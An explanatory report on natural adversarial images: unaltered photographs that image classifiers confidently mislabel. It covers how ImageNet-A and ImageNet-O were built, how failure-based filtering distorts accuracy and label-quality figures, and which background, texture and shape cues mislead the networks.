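# Natural adversarial images: why classifiers are confidently wrong on easy photographs, and why human overseers miss it

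## What natural adversarial images are and how they differ from crafted ones

A natural adversarial image is an unaltered photograph that people recognise easily but that an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, gets wrong. The classifier often reports near-certainty in its wrong answer. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the paper from which most later work takes the term, gives two examples. ResNet-50, a very widely used neural network, labelled a fox squirrel "sea lion" and a dragonfly "manhole cover", both with 99% confidence. On everyday pictures of the 200 kinds of object in the study, typical classifiers are right at least 90% of the time.

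Computer-vision researchers study these images because they expose weaknesses that standard tests miss. People concerned with supervising automated systems study them because a supervisor needs some idea of when a system will fail, and a clear photograph of a squirrel gives little hint that a classifier will label it a sea lion.

### Classifiers, labels and confidence

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, x, with three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel (red, green and blue). For every label k on a fixed list, the network computes a number pₖ(x). These numbers are never negative and always add up to 1, so they have the form of probabilities. The classifier's answer, f(x), is the label with the largest number, and its confidence is that number. A confidence of 99% in "sea lion" leaves about 1% for all the other labels together, including "fox squirrel". Numbers with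 the form of probabilities may still be unreliable, so we have to measure whether answers given at 99% confidence are right 99 times in 100.

The numbers depend on training. Engineers take a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and adjust the network's parameters little by little until it gives high probability to those labels. For most of the classifiers discussed here, the training set comes from ImageNet, a database of roughly 14 million labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories. Researchers usually use a subset with 1,000 categories, whose names become the classifier's label list.

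The list has separate entries for Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers but none for verdigris, the green crust on old copper. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave ResNet-50 a photograph of verdigris, it answered "jigsaw puzzle", again with 99% confidence. A standard classifier has no label for "none of these", so ResNet-50 could not have answered correctly. At best, it could have spread its probability thinly across many labels. Pictures like this belong to a collection called ImageNet-O. The squirrel and the dragonfly, whose correct labels are on the list, come from its larger companion, ImageNet-A.

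Human overseers here are people who predict, check or override a classifier's answers. Anyone who sees the squirrel next to the label "sea lion" will catch the mistake. It is harder to decide beforehand which photographs the classifier can handle alone, because the overseer can only guess how it will behave. A reviewer who reads a list of answers and confidences without opening the pictures will find nothing odd about "sea lion" at 99%.

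### Crafted images

The more familiar way to make a classifier err is to alter the picture. Take a photograph x that the classifier labels correctly as y. A crafted adversarial image x′ is the same photograph plus a small change δ:

x′ = x + δ, where f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the picture, a grid of the same size, ‖δ‖ measures how large the change is, and ε is a limit that the image's maker sets in advance. One common measure is the largest change to any single red, green or blue value. With ε = 2, no value changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

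Random changes of that size rarely do any harm. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the search for a harmful δ works because adjusting any pixel shifts the output probabilities slightly. Someone who has the network's parameters can calculate the direction of that shift for every pixel at once, change all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, and repeat. The search can aim for any wrong label or a particular one. For a particular label, it looks for the x′ that minimizes −log p(x′), where p is that label's probability, which is the same as maximizing the probability itself.

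In a much-reproduced example, a small change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the change is less than one step on the 255-step scale of pixel values, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

Natural adversarial images differ from crafted ones first in their origin. Someone has to make a crafted image with some classifier in mind. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues defined an adversarial example in 2017 as an input "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", a definition that both Elsayed and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues quote. The photographer of the squirrel had no such intention. For natural images, the only adversarial step is selection, in which researchers gather many photographs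 and keep only those that a chosen classifier mislabels. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, note that the plainer name for such pictures is test-time errors. An attacker could still exploit them by finding a photograph that the classifier mislabels and submitting it unaltered.

A crafted image also has an original, x, that the classifier labeled correctly. Subtracting x from x′ gives the entire cause of the error. The squirrel photograph has no earlier version that the classifier got right, so finding what in its content misled the classifier takes experiment or guesswork. Researchers normally give a crafted image the label of its clean original, assuming that δ was too small to change what the picture shows, whereas the label of a natural image depends entirely on people's judgment of what is in it.

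Crafted images, unlike natural ones, have also been tampered with. A person may overlook the perturbation, but comparing the image with the original file or magnifying it strongly would reveal it. Many defences try to remove the perturbation or make the network insensitive to it. Collins and colleagues point out that a natural adversarial image has no perturbation for such defences to act on, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on crafted images did not help with natural ones. A human reviewer who looks for signs of manipulation will also find none, and will correctly report that the photograph is genuine.

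The formal definitions can hide this difference. Collins and colleagues write O(x) for the label that a perfect human judge would give and define natural adversarial samples as natural images for which f(x) ≠ O(x). They define crafted ones as images x + δ, with x natural and δ within the bound, for which f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ). Since δ may be zero, every natural case also counts as a crafted one, as they conclude. This follows from their definitions, but only because they omit the condition f(x) = y, which requires the classifier to be right about the original image. With that condition, a photograph that the classifier got wrong from the start no longer qualifies as crafted by setting δ to zero.

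### Three meanings of "natural"

The term "natural adversarial examples" has three quite different uses in the literature. The oldest comes from Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016). *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* asked whether a tiny change could correct some misclassified images, just as a tiny change can spoil a correct classification. It called an image x with correct label y natural adversarial if the classifier f gets it wrong, f(x) ≠ y, but f(x + η) = y for some imperceptible change η. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a man as a woman, and the change that corrects the label is so faint that the researchers had to magnify it fifty times to print it.

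They worked with CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face photographs, and trained one network for each of 40 attributes, such as "male", "young" or "wearing hat". By their count, nearly 73% of the training images the networks got wrong were repairable in this way. They had expected further training to remove these errors, but it did not. Using their own search method on 1,000 images across all the attributes, they found 2,918 repairable errors after two passes through the training set and 2,753 after training had finished. Of these, 1,639 appeared in both counts. In a later version of the work, *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) suggest that two pictures can be close pixel by pixel but not in the network's internal representation.

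This finding is about how close an error is to a correct answer and has little to do with how the picture looks to a person. Some of the attributes, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of taste, so many people might agree with a "wrong" answer. If a classifier is so fragile that small changes flip almost any answer, small changes will also correct almost every error it makes.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same term for an unmodified photograph that reliably fools classifiers, without referring to any perturbation, real or hypothetical. They add three requirements that a bare definition like f(x) ≠ O(x) lacks. A person must have judged the image clear, it must show only one of the listed objects, and the mistake must be a serious one. They therefore left out confusions between Norwich and Norfolk terriers and kept to classes where an error would be about as serious as mistaking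 a Persian cat for a candle.

In the third use, the images come from a generative model, a network that produces pictures. Zhao, Dua and Singh used the term this way in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), two years before Hendrycks and colleagues. They objected that the noise in ordinary crafted images is meaningless and unlike anything a classifier would meet in use. So they trained a generator that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture, and a second network that finds the z for a given picture. Starting from the original picture's z, they then searched for the nearest z whose picture gets a different label. The altered image looks like something a person might have produced. Fading the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5, for instance, was enough to get it labelled "3". "Natural" here describes the look of an image that an algorithm made in order to cause an error.

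Newer papers use better image generators but still don't agree on what "natural" means. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) reserves the term for images that a generator builds from random noise and calls altered versions of existing pictures "unrestricted", though it notes that some authors use the two terms interchangeably. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) starts from a given photograph. A language model proposes edits to the background, weather, materials or colours, and an image editor makes them, until the classifier fails or has been queried 100 times. The paper calls the results "natural adversarial examples", but under *VENOM*'s definitions they would be unrestricted. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites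 Hendrycks and colleagues in defining natural adversarial examples as real-world samples, but generates its own with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program.

The conclusions a failure rate can support depend on which meaning of the term is used. A generated picture may fail to show what its maker asked for, and then the classifier is hardly to blame. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated clean pictures from ImageNet label names, before any attack, a ResNet-50 agreed with the intended label only 40% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% after they dropped ambiguous names such as "drake" and "black widow". A generator's high success rate also doesn't measure how often classifiers get real photographs wrong, because the generator was searching for failures. From here on, this report uses "natural adversarial image" as Hendrycks and colleagues do, to mean a real, unmodified photograph that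 is easy for people but that the classifier gets wrong.

### Whether crafted images sway people too

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested researchers' long-held assumption that the perturbations in crafted images have no effect on human vision. They chose conditions that made an effect as likely as possible. They designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, and allowed a fairly large change (ε = 32). Thirty-eight people then saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

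A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the picture worse. To control for this, the experimenters also showed images with the same perturbation turned upside down, which does equal damage but no longer lines up with the picture. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up, but the effect was far from universal. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse on those images than on the control. In another condition, neither label was correct (for example, an aeroplane was altered to push networks towards "dog"), and people chose the label favoured by the perturbation more often than chance. According to the paper, perturbations of this size generally do not change what people say the picture is when they have unlimited time.

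Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in a follow-up published in August 2023. Google DeepMind, where several of them worked, published a popular account in January 2024, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024). Participants saw two almost identical versions of one picture, such as a vase of flowers, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing at random. Yet across several experiments with close to 400 people each, they picked the version altered towards the label they were asked about slightly more often than not, even at ε = 2.

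The effect is real but very small. At ε = 2, in the experiment that pitted two false labels against each other, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The choices of a network that was not used to make the images matched it on 85.3%. When people were asked to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at ε = 16. Without a time limit, the clearest increase in errors came at ε = 32, where the error rate in telling cats from dogs rose to 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the flipped control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation may just have hidden useful detail. In a separate dispute, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) argues that people can work out which label a machine will give a crafted image, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović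 and colleagues, 2020) challenges that claim.

All these perception experiments test for a trace of the machine's error in human judgement. There is no reason to look for one with natural adversarial images, because people are not fooled by them. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. This is a rough estimate based on their own graduate students, who knew the label list well, but it is far above the accuracy of the classifiers that fail on the same pictures. A person looking at the squirrel easily recognises it and does not see a sea lion. It is uncertain whether that person would expect the classifier to say anything other than "squirrel".

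## How the images are collected and what the selection does to the numbers

Much of the evidence on natural adversarial images comes from test sets built by adversarial filtration, in which researchers gather many images and discard every one that a chosen classifier gets right. Researchers first used the method to build language tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to images with ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. Because these sets keep only images that the chosen classifier got wrong, even a simple accuracy figure needs more careful interpretation than one from a random sample.

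### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues began with the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and kept 200, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious mistake. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), things that have changed much since 2012 ("iPod"), very broad classes ("spiral") and classes that are often the background of a picture ("valley"). They also broke up groups of overlapping classes, such as "honeycomb", "bee", "bee house" and "bee eater".

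ImageNet's own test set was too small to supply the pictures, since filtering would have left some classes with none. The team therefore downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. At this stage, the labels came only from users' tags or identifications.

Two ResNet-50 networks then did the filtering. Both had learned the 1,000 classes. The team trained one of them further on the chosen 200, and for the other simply ignored the 800 outputs it did not need. Each network received ten crops of every photograph, by convention the four corners, the centre and the mirror image of each. Writing c₁ to c₁₀ for the crops, f₁ and f₂ for the two networks and y for the label, a photograph stayed in only if

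fᵢ(cⱼ) ≠ y for i = 1, 2 and j = 1, …, 10,

and if neither network gave y more than 15% confidence. One correct answer in twenty attempts was enough to remove it.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others among the remaining images. To get varied errors, the team shortlisted at most 15 images for each type of confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then selected clear pictures by hand from the shortlist, each showing only one of the listed objects. Building the two sets took several months, and ImageNet-A ended up with 7,500 images.

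The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those.

Dividing 8,925 by 81,413 gives about 11%, but this is not an error rate for dragonflies, and it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low. The twenty attempts lower it, because a network in ordinary use gets one attempt per picture, and many photographs it would get wrong on that attempt must have been dropped when another crop gave the right answer. Choosing among 200 labels also lowers it, because that is easier than choosing among 1,000. Bad tags raise it, since a network that finds no dragonfly in a picture of an empty pond is counted as wrong. The photographs that iNaturalist's users upload are also not a random sample of what a classifier would be given elsewhere.

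The final 80 images are even weaker evidence of how common such errors are. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that they could have selected hundreds more dragonflies with more time, so the size of the set depends on how long the students spent selecting. The cap of 15 also makes the mix of errors in the set different from the natural mix.

### ImageNet-O and the role of confidence

ImageNet-O needs a different filter because its pictures, like the verdigris photograph, have no correct label on the list. There are therefore no correct answers to discard. A classifier fails on these pictures when it assigns any label with high confidence.

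To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues took the full ImageNet database, deleted the 1,000 standard classes and ran a ResNet-50 over the rest. They gave each picture an anomaly score,

s(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x),

which is simply the classifier's confidence with a minus sign, so that an unsure answer scores high. They kept pictures with low scores, those that the network confidently assigned to a class on its list, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. The label list again has 200 classes, though not the same 200 as for ImageNet-A.

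Earlier tests of this kind took their anomalies from collections of scenes or textures, or used artificial blobs. Such images differ from ImageNet photographs in so many ways that a program can sometimes spot them from simple image statistics. Images in the unused ImageNet categories were collected in the same way as those in the standard ones, so a Tyrannosaurus in ImageNet-O looks much like the triceratops pictures in the training set and differs mainly in being another animal.

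ImageNet-A has no comparable requirement of high confidence, because its 15% rule limits only the probability of the correct class. If a network gives "fox squirrel" 1%, it might put nearly all of the remaining 99% on "sea lion", or spread it over the other 199 labels so that the top answer gets only 2% or 3%. The image would pass in either case. The filtering networks misclassify every ImageNet-A image by construction, but not always confidently, and the squirrel at 99% is at the high end of a wide range.

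*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples from another network, a ResNeXt-50. It labelled a stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, a lynx "park bench" with 73%, and a garter snake "stone wall" with only 32%. The paper also says that ImageNet-A's designers deleted images misclassified with low confidence. That would have left only confident errors, but the original ImageNet-A paper limits only the confidence in the correct class.

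### How easy the pictures are for people

The estimate of about 90% human accuracy on ImageNet-A comes from graduate students who knew the label list, and students also made the final selection of images. Some of those tested may therefore have judged images that they or their colleagues had chosen for clarity. The figure is best read as the accuracy that well-prepared people can reach.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much preparation matters. They trained four adults on 600 ordinary ImageNet pictures, three from each of the 200 classes, then tested them on 200 more. Only two reached the required 90% accuracy, and they went on to label 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus. Li and colleagues had made this set of 3,286 images by cropping out much of the background from ImageNet-A photographs and keeping only those that a ResNet-50 still got wrong. The two people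 labeled 79.5% and 76.7% of the pictures correctly.

These scores don't refute the 90%, because the pictures had gone through a second round of filtering and had lost context that helps people as well as machines. At least one of the two annotators was right on 553 of the 600 pictures, or 92%, so few were unrecognizable. But the experiment involved only two people, and two others failed on ordinary photographs, which shows that "easy for people" partly means "easy for people who know the list of labels". Someone may see that an animal is a large spotted cat but not produce the label "lynx".

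Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how far ImageNet-A as a whole differs from ordinary ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance. The calculation runs both sets of images through a standard network and records its internal responses. It then summarises each set by the average response μ and by a matrix Σ that describes how the responses vary together:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

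Two sets with the same averages and the same pattern of variation have a distance of zero. ImageNet's validation and test sets, which come from the same collection process, are 0.99 apart. ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set and about 50.25 from the test set.

ImageNet-A is clearly a different kind of collection from ImageNet, but the distance between them does not show why. Photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr might differ from ImageNet's even before filtering. Separating the effect of the source from the effect of the filtering would require measuring the unfiltered downloads too.

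### What a score on the set measures

The ResNet-50 used for filtering scores 0.00% on ImageNet-A in the comparison by Li and colleagues because the procedure removed every picture it got right. The score also depends on how the pictures are framed, since the ten crops changed the position of the frame but not the magnification. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping it to the centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

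The scores of classifiers that took no part in the filtering are more informative, and they are the main reply to the charge that ImageNet-A is just a list of one network's accidental errors. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of a large pool of photographs and their errors are unrelated, the second will still be right on about 90% of the pictures the first gets wrong. DenseNet-121, a network of a different design from ResNet-50, is right on about 2% of ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the images also fool every other model they tried, including vision transformers, which work without the convolutions that ResNet-50 relies on. They note that in language tests, by contrast, examples that fooled one model had not reliably fooled weaker ones.

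Transfer shows that classifiers share the errors, but it does not make the set equally fair to all of them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this problem with language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the test questions from four English-language tasks with each of 18 models in turn. Their method repeatedly trains simple classifiers on the model's internal representations and discards the questions that these classifiers mostly answer correctly. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all models, but hardest for those built on the same base as the filtering model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Those filtered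 scores were so close together that a few questions could change the ranking.

The same distortion is likely in ImageNet-A and may well be stronger. Language filters usually remove the easiest items, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest and ignored those of middling difficulty. A new ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch scored 2.17%, so the set is almost as hard for it as for the original. But AlexNet, an older and weaker network with a quite different design, does slightly worse still, so similarity to the filter network cannot be the whole explanation.

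A larger comparison suggests that general ability matters too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers and plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50, a point they call the "knee". Classifiers with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy, each additional percentage point on ordinary pictures comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Test sets collected without using a classifier to select the images show no such bend. Models lose less accuracy on them at first, but later models regain it slowly.

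Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtration may produce a test that is hard only for the models available at the time. They point to Swag, a filtered test of common sense about everyday situations. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new language model, BERT, reached 86%.

This criticism is compatible with the finding of transfer, because the two concern different uses of the set. The failure of so many models that played no part in selecting the images is good evidence that the classifiers of around 2019 shared blind spots that didn't show up in their ordinary test scores. ImageNet-A is much worse for measuring progress, because a rise from 2% to 20% may reflect a modest general improvement that carried a model past the bend.

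None of these scores gives the prevalence of such errors, the share of all images met in use that the classifier gets wrong. Write A for the kind of picture that would pass the filter. The overall error rate is then

P(wrong) = P(wrong | A) · P(A) + P(wrong | not A) · P(not A).

ImageNet-A can be used to estimate the first factor, P(wrong | A), for any classifier, but not P(A), how often such pictures turn up. A hospital or warehouse would have to estimate P(A) by checking a random sample of its own images. A classifier with 98% error on ImageNet-A could be wrong on one in ten of the hospital's images, or on one in a thousand.

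### Wrong and doubtful labels

Filtering by failure also concentrates bad labels. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 downloaded photographs have the wrong label, and a classifier gets 90% of the rest right. It misclassifies 990 of the correctly labeled photographs. It also counts as wrong on nearly all of the other 100, because its answer doesn't match the false label. Discarding its successes raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to about 9%. Transfer to other classifiers doesn't rule out a bad label, because every competent classifier will fail to match it. Only selection by hand can remove these pictures.

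Researchers have seen this happen in other collections. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel reviewed the mistakes that a model made on ImageNet. The panel judged some of the answers correct, often because the model had named another object in the picture, and blamed the original label for others. Phang and colleagues likewise found that their filter tended to select questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Taesiri and colleagues faced the same problem when they built ImageNet-Hard from pictures that a strong model got wrong at all 324 combinations of zoom and position. They removed 2,280 of the 13,630 candidates after annotators reviewed the doubtful labels, but they still estimate that 14.7% of the labels in the finished set are unreliable.

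The most concrete evidence about ImageNet-A's labels comes from Li and colleagues, who asked ten volunteers to draw boxes around the objects. The researchers dropped 127 of the 7,500 pictures, or 1.7%, because these showed objects of several classes or because the volunteers could not find the labelled object even when told what it was. One picture contains a pug and a Rottweiler, which are both among the dataset's 200 classes. A picture labelled "ambulance" has no ambulance in it, and one labelled "cucumber" shows someone wearing eyeshades that look like cucumber slices. Because the volunteers were told which object to look for, they probably let some wrong labels through.

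Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, arrive at a larger number by a statistical route. They ran two recent models with different habits of error, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and looked only at pictures on which the two gave the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the relevant classes, with labels that the team had carefully corrected, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A the models agreed on 3,541 pictures, and their shared answer differed from the official label in 14.80% of them. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to bad labels:

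(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433 images.

That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A. They present this figure as a lower bound because it excludes every picture on which the two models disagreed. Of the six ImageNet variants they checked, ImageNet-A shows the largest increase over the ordinary rate.

The bound depends on their stated assumption that the models behave the same way on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. There is reason to doubt this, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ImageNet-A pictures for misleading classifiers. Two models might well agree on a wrong answer more than 2.57% of the time. Some of the 433 could then be real mistakes by both models, and others could be pictures with a correct label and a second listed object. The figure is a reasonable estimate but not a guaranteed minimum.

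Li and colleagues cite a large classifier that scores 83.7% on ImageNet-A, which also puts a rough ceiling on the share of wrong labels. A model will seldom agree with a false label by chance, so not many more than 16% of the labels can be wrong. Bad labels therefore cannot explain why older networks failed on nearly the whole set. They matter much more for a strong model, because they may account for a fair part of its few remaining "errors".

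A more serious problem with ImageNet-O is its assumption that a picture from an unlisted category shows nothing from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The unlisted category "pickle", for example, overlaps with the listed class "cucumber". Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random ImageNet-O images and, leaving aside unclear cases, found an object from the standard classes in 20.2% of them. Even trained annotators can miss such objects. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, rechecked 474 ImageNet validation pictures that trained annotators had marked as showing none of the 1,000 classes, and found at least one of the classes in 197 of them.

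Such pictures count against the better classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example from one of the sets they audited, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counts as a failure on the test. A ResNet-50 passed because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

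## What in the picture misleads the classifier

Bad labels and overlooked second objects explain only a small part of ImageNet-A. Most of its pictures plainly show the labelled object, so something else about them must mislead classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate pictures while building the set, and noticed that classifiers seemed to respond to backgrounds, textures, colours, and simple visual features that many different things share. Other researchers later suggested that the object's size and position also matter. These explanations began as impressions, and almost any explanation of an error looks plausible after the fact. Experiments that change one thing in a picture and check whether the classifier's answer changes provide better evidence.

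### Shortcut learning

Training gives a network no information about which part of a picture the label refers to. For a training picture x whose correct label is k, it reduces the loss

L = −log pₖ(x),

which depends only on the probability of the correct label. If most training pictures of cows also show grass, a response to grass lowers the loss just as a response to horns does, and training strengthens both.

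*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures but fails on pictures that differ systematically from them. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separated the two perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that people intended the network to use shape, and it learned position instead. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the experimenters moved the shapes.

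Once a simple cue works, learning a second one also does little to reduce the loss. Geirhos and colleagues add that the network's design affects which shortcuts it can use. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have used position in the toy example.

Shortcut learning explains how a classifier can score 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and almost nothing on ImageNet-A, but it explains individual errors much less well. A shortcut is by definition a rule that fails on unfamiliar pictures, so saying that one caused the squirrel to be labelled "sea lion" explains little until someone identifies the cue and shows that adding or removing it changes the label.

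### Background and clutter

The label applies to the whole picture, so things that often surround an object can become cues for it. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and feeders with hummingbirds.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested such associations directly. They split the raw score that a network gives to class k, before it becomes a probability, into a sum:

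gₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

Each α is the contribution of one component, meaning one way in which the training pictures of that class differ from each other. For "hummingbird", one of the largest contributions came from feeders, which are visible in 15% of the class's training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. A researcher inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a second researcher checked the findings. They agreed that 322 components, in 233 classes, responded mainly to something other than the object.

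The team then searched the web for photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled feeders with no bird as "hummingbird", even when a bee was sitting on the feeder and "bee" was on the label list. This is strong evidence, because the cue alone produced the label. It also shows that a cue can have this effect without appearing in most of the training pictures. But the team used the same components to find the test photographs, so the result does not measure how often a feeder misleads a classifier.

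A busy or unfamiliar background may also mislead a classifier, even if it contains no single telltale object. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet-A's backgrounds were larger, more cluttered and more unusual than those in ordinary ImageNet. Some pictures showed stingrays lying on the shore or hanging in the air, for example. The team then made saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an answer, for 100 random ImageNet-A pictures. For about 70% of the errors, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. The classifier answered "volcano" for a stingray because of its surroundings, and "park bench" for a lynx because of the wooden bridge under it.

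Li and colleagues used object detectors to test whether the background caused the errors. A detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and classifies the contents of each one. The researchers took the label of the box with the highest confidence score as the detector's answer. They also had ten volunteers draw boxes around the objects, and gave plain classifiers only the contents of those boxes. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet-A pictures that each network classified correctly.

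| Network | Whole picture | Whole picture, enlarged | As part of a detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | – | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | – | 54.0 | 59.6 |

The detector built on a network trained with AdvProp, a method that adds crafted adversarial images to the training set, reached 53.95%, then the highest score for any model trained only on ImageNet. The detectors had an advantage over the plain classifiers because they had learned from about 88,500 pictures with boxes drawn around an object. Even so, every network improved once something or someone located the object for it.

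Cropping tightly around a small object removes the background and also enlarges the object, because the network resizes whatever it receives. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by feeding ResNet-50 the crops with the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% for enlarged crops. They attribute the first 17 points to removing the background and the other eight to enlargement.

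This split is approximate. The filter had removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so almost any change to the pictures would have raised its score a little. But some of the unenlarged crops were 28 pixels across or smaller, far below the 224 pixels the network normally receives, which probably made removing the background look less helpful than it is.

Classifiers still made many errors after much of the background was cropped out. To build ImageNet-A-Plus, Li and colleagues left out very small objects, cropped the other pictures so that each object filled about as much of the frame as it usually does in ImageNet (around 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox), and kept those that ResNet-50 still got wrong. The best classifier they tried got 49.57% of these pictures right, up from 35.48% on the uncropped versions but nearly 30 points below the two people they tested.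 Those two people could look back at their training pictures during the test but did so fewer than ten times.

Some of the remaining errors involved unusual shapes, such as a chameleon labelled "lynx" and a red fox labelled "flamingo". ResNet-50 also labelled a monarch butterfly under gauze "apron". Li and colleagues attribute the gap between people and classifiers to variation in the objects themselves, including when they are seen from odd angles or partly hidden. The classifiers also did better on pictures that both people recognised than on those that one or both missed, so some of what makes these pictures hard for classifiers also makes them hard for people.

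### Texture and colour

Texture is the fine, repeated pattern of a surface, such as fur, scales or mesh. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People tended to answer "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". If classifiers depend on texture this much, a misleading surface alone might cause an error in an ordinary photograph.

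Hendrycks and colleagues changed the colours of a picture that a classifier had confidently mislabelled "banana", and the classifier then labelled it correctly. They also thought that colour and texture caused several errors on dragonflies. DenseNet-121 labelled one of their dragonflies "banana", and Luo, Roads and Love (2021) reproduce that image in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The recolouring shows that colour was necessary for one error, but a single picture is not enough to tell how common such errors are.

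Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, make a much larger claim, that texture bias explains why natural adversarial images exist. They noticed that ImageNet-A pictures wrongly labelled "honeycomb" had very similar surfaces, whatever the pictures showed. To measure such links, they gave classifiers 362,880 artificial pictures of pure texture in 56 classes, such as "striped" or "grid", and counted the labels. Their Texture Association Value for texture i and label j is

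TAVᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ · (1 − Hᵢ) · Qᵢⱼ · (1 − Hⱼ).

P is the share of pictures of texture i that received label j, and Q is the share of pictures with label j that showed texture i. The two H terms are entropies, which measure how widely a texture's pictures were spread over labels and how widely a label's pictures were spread over textures. The value is high only when a texture and a label occur almost exclusively with each other, as "grid" and "window screen" did. ResNet-50 labelled more than 25,000 of the pure textures with over 96% confidence, so texture alone can produce a confident answer.

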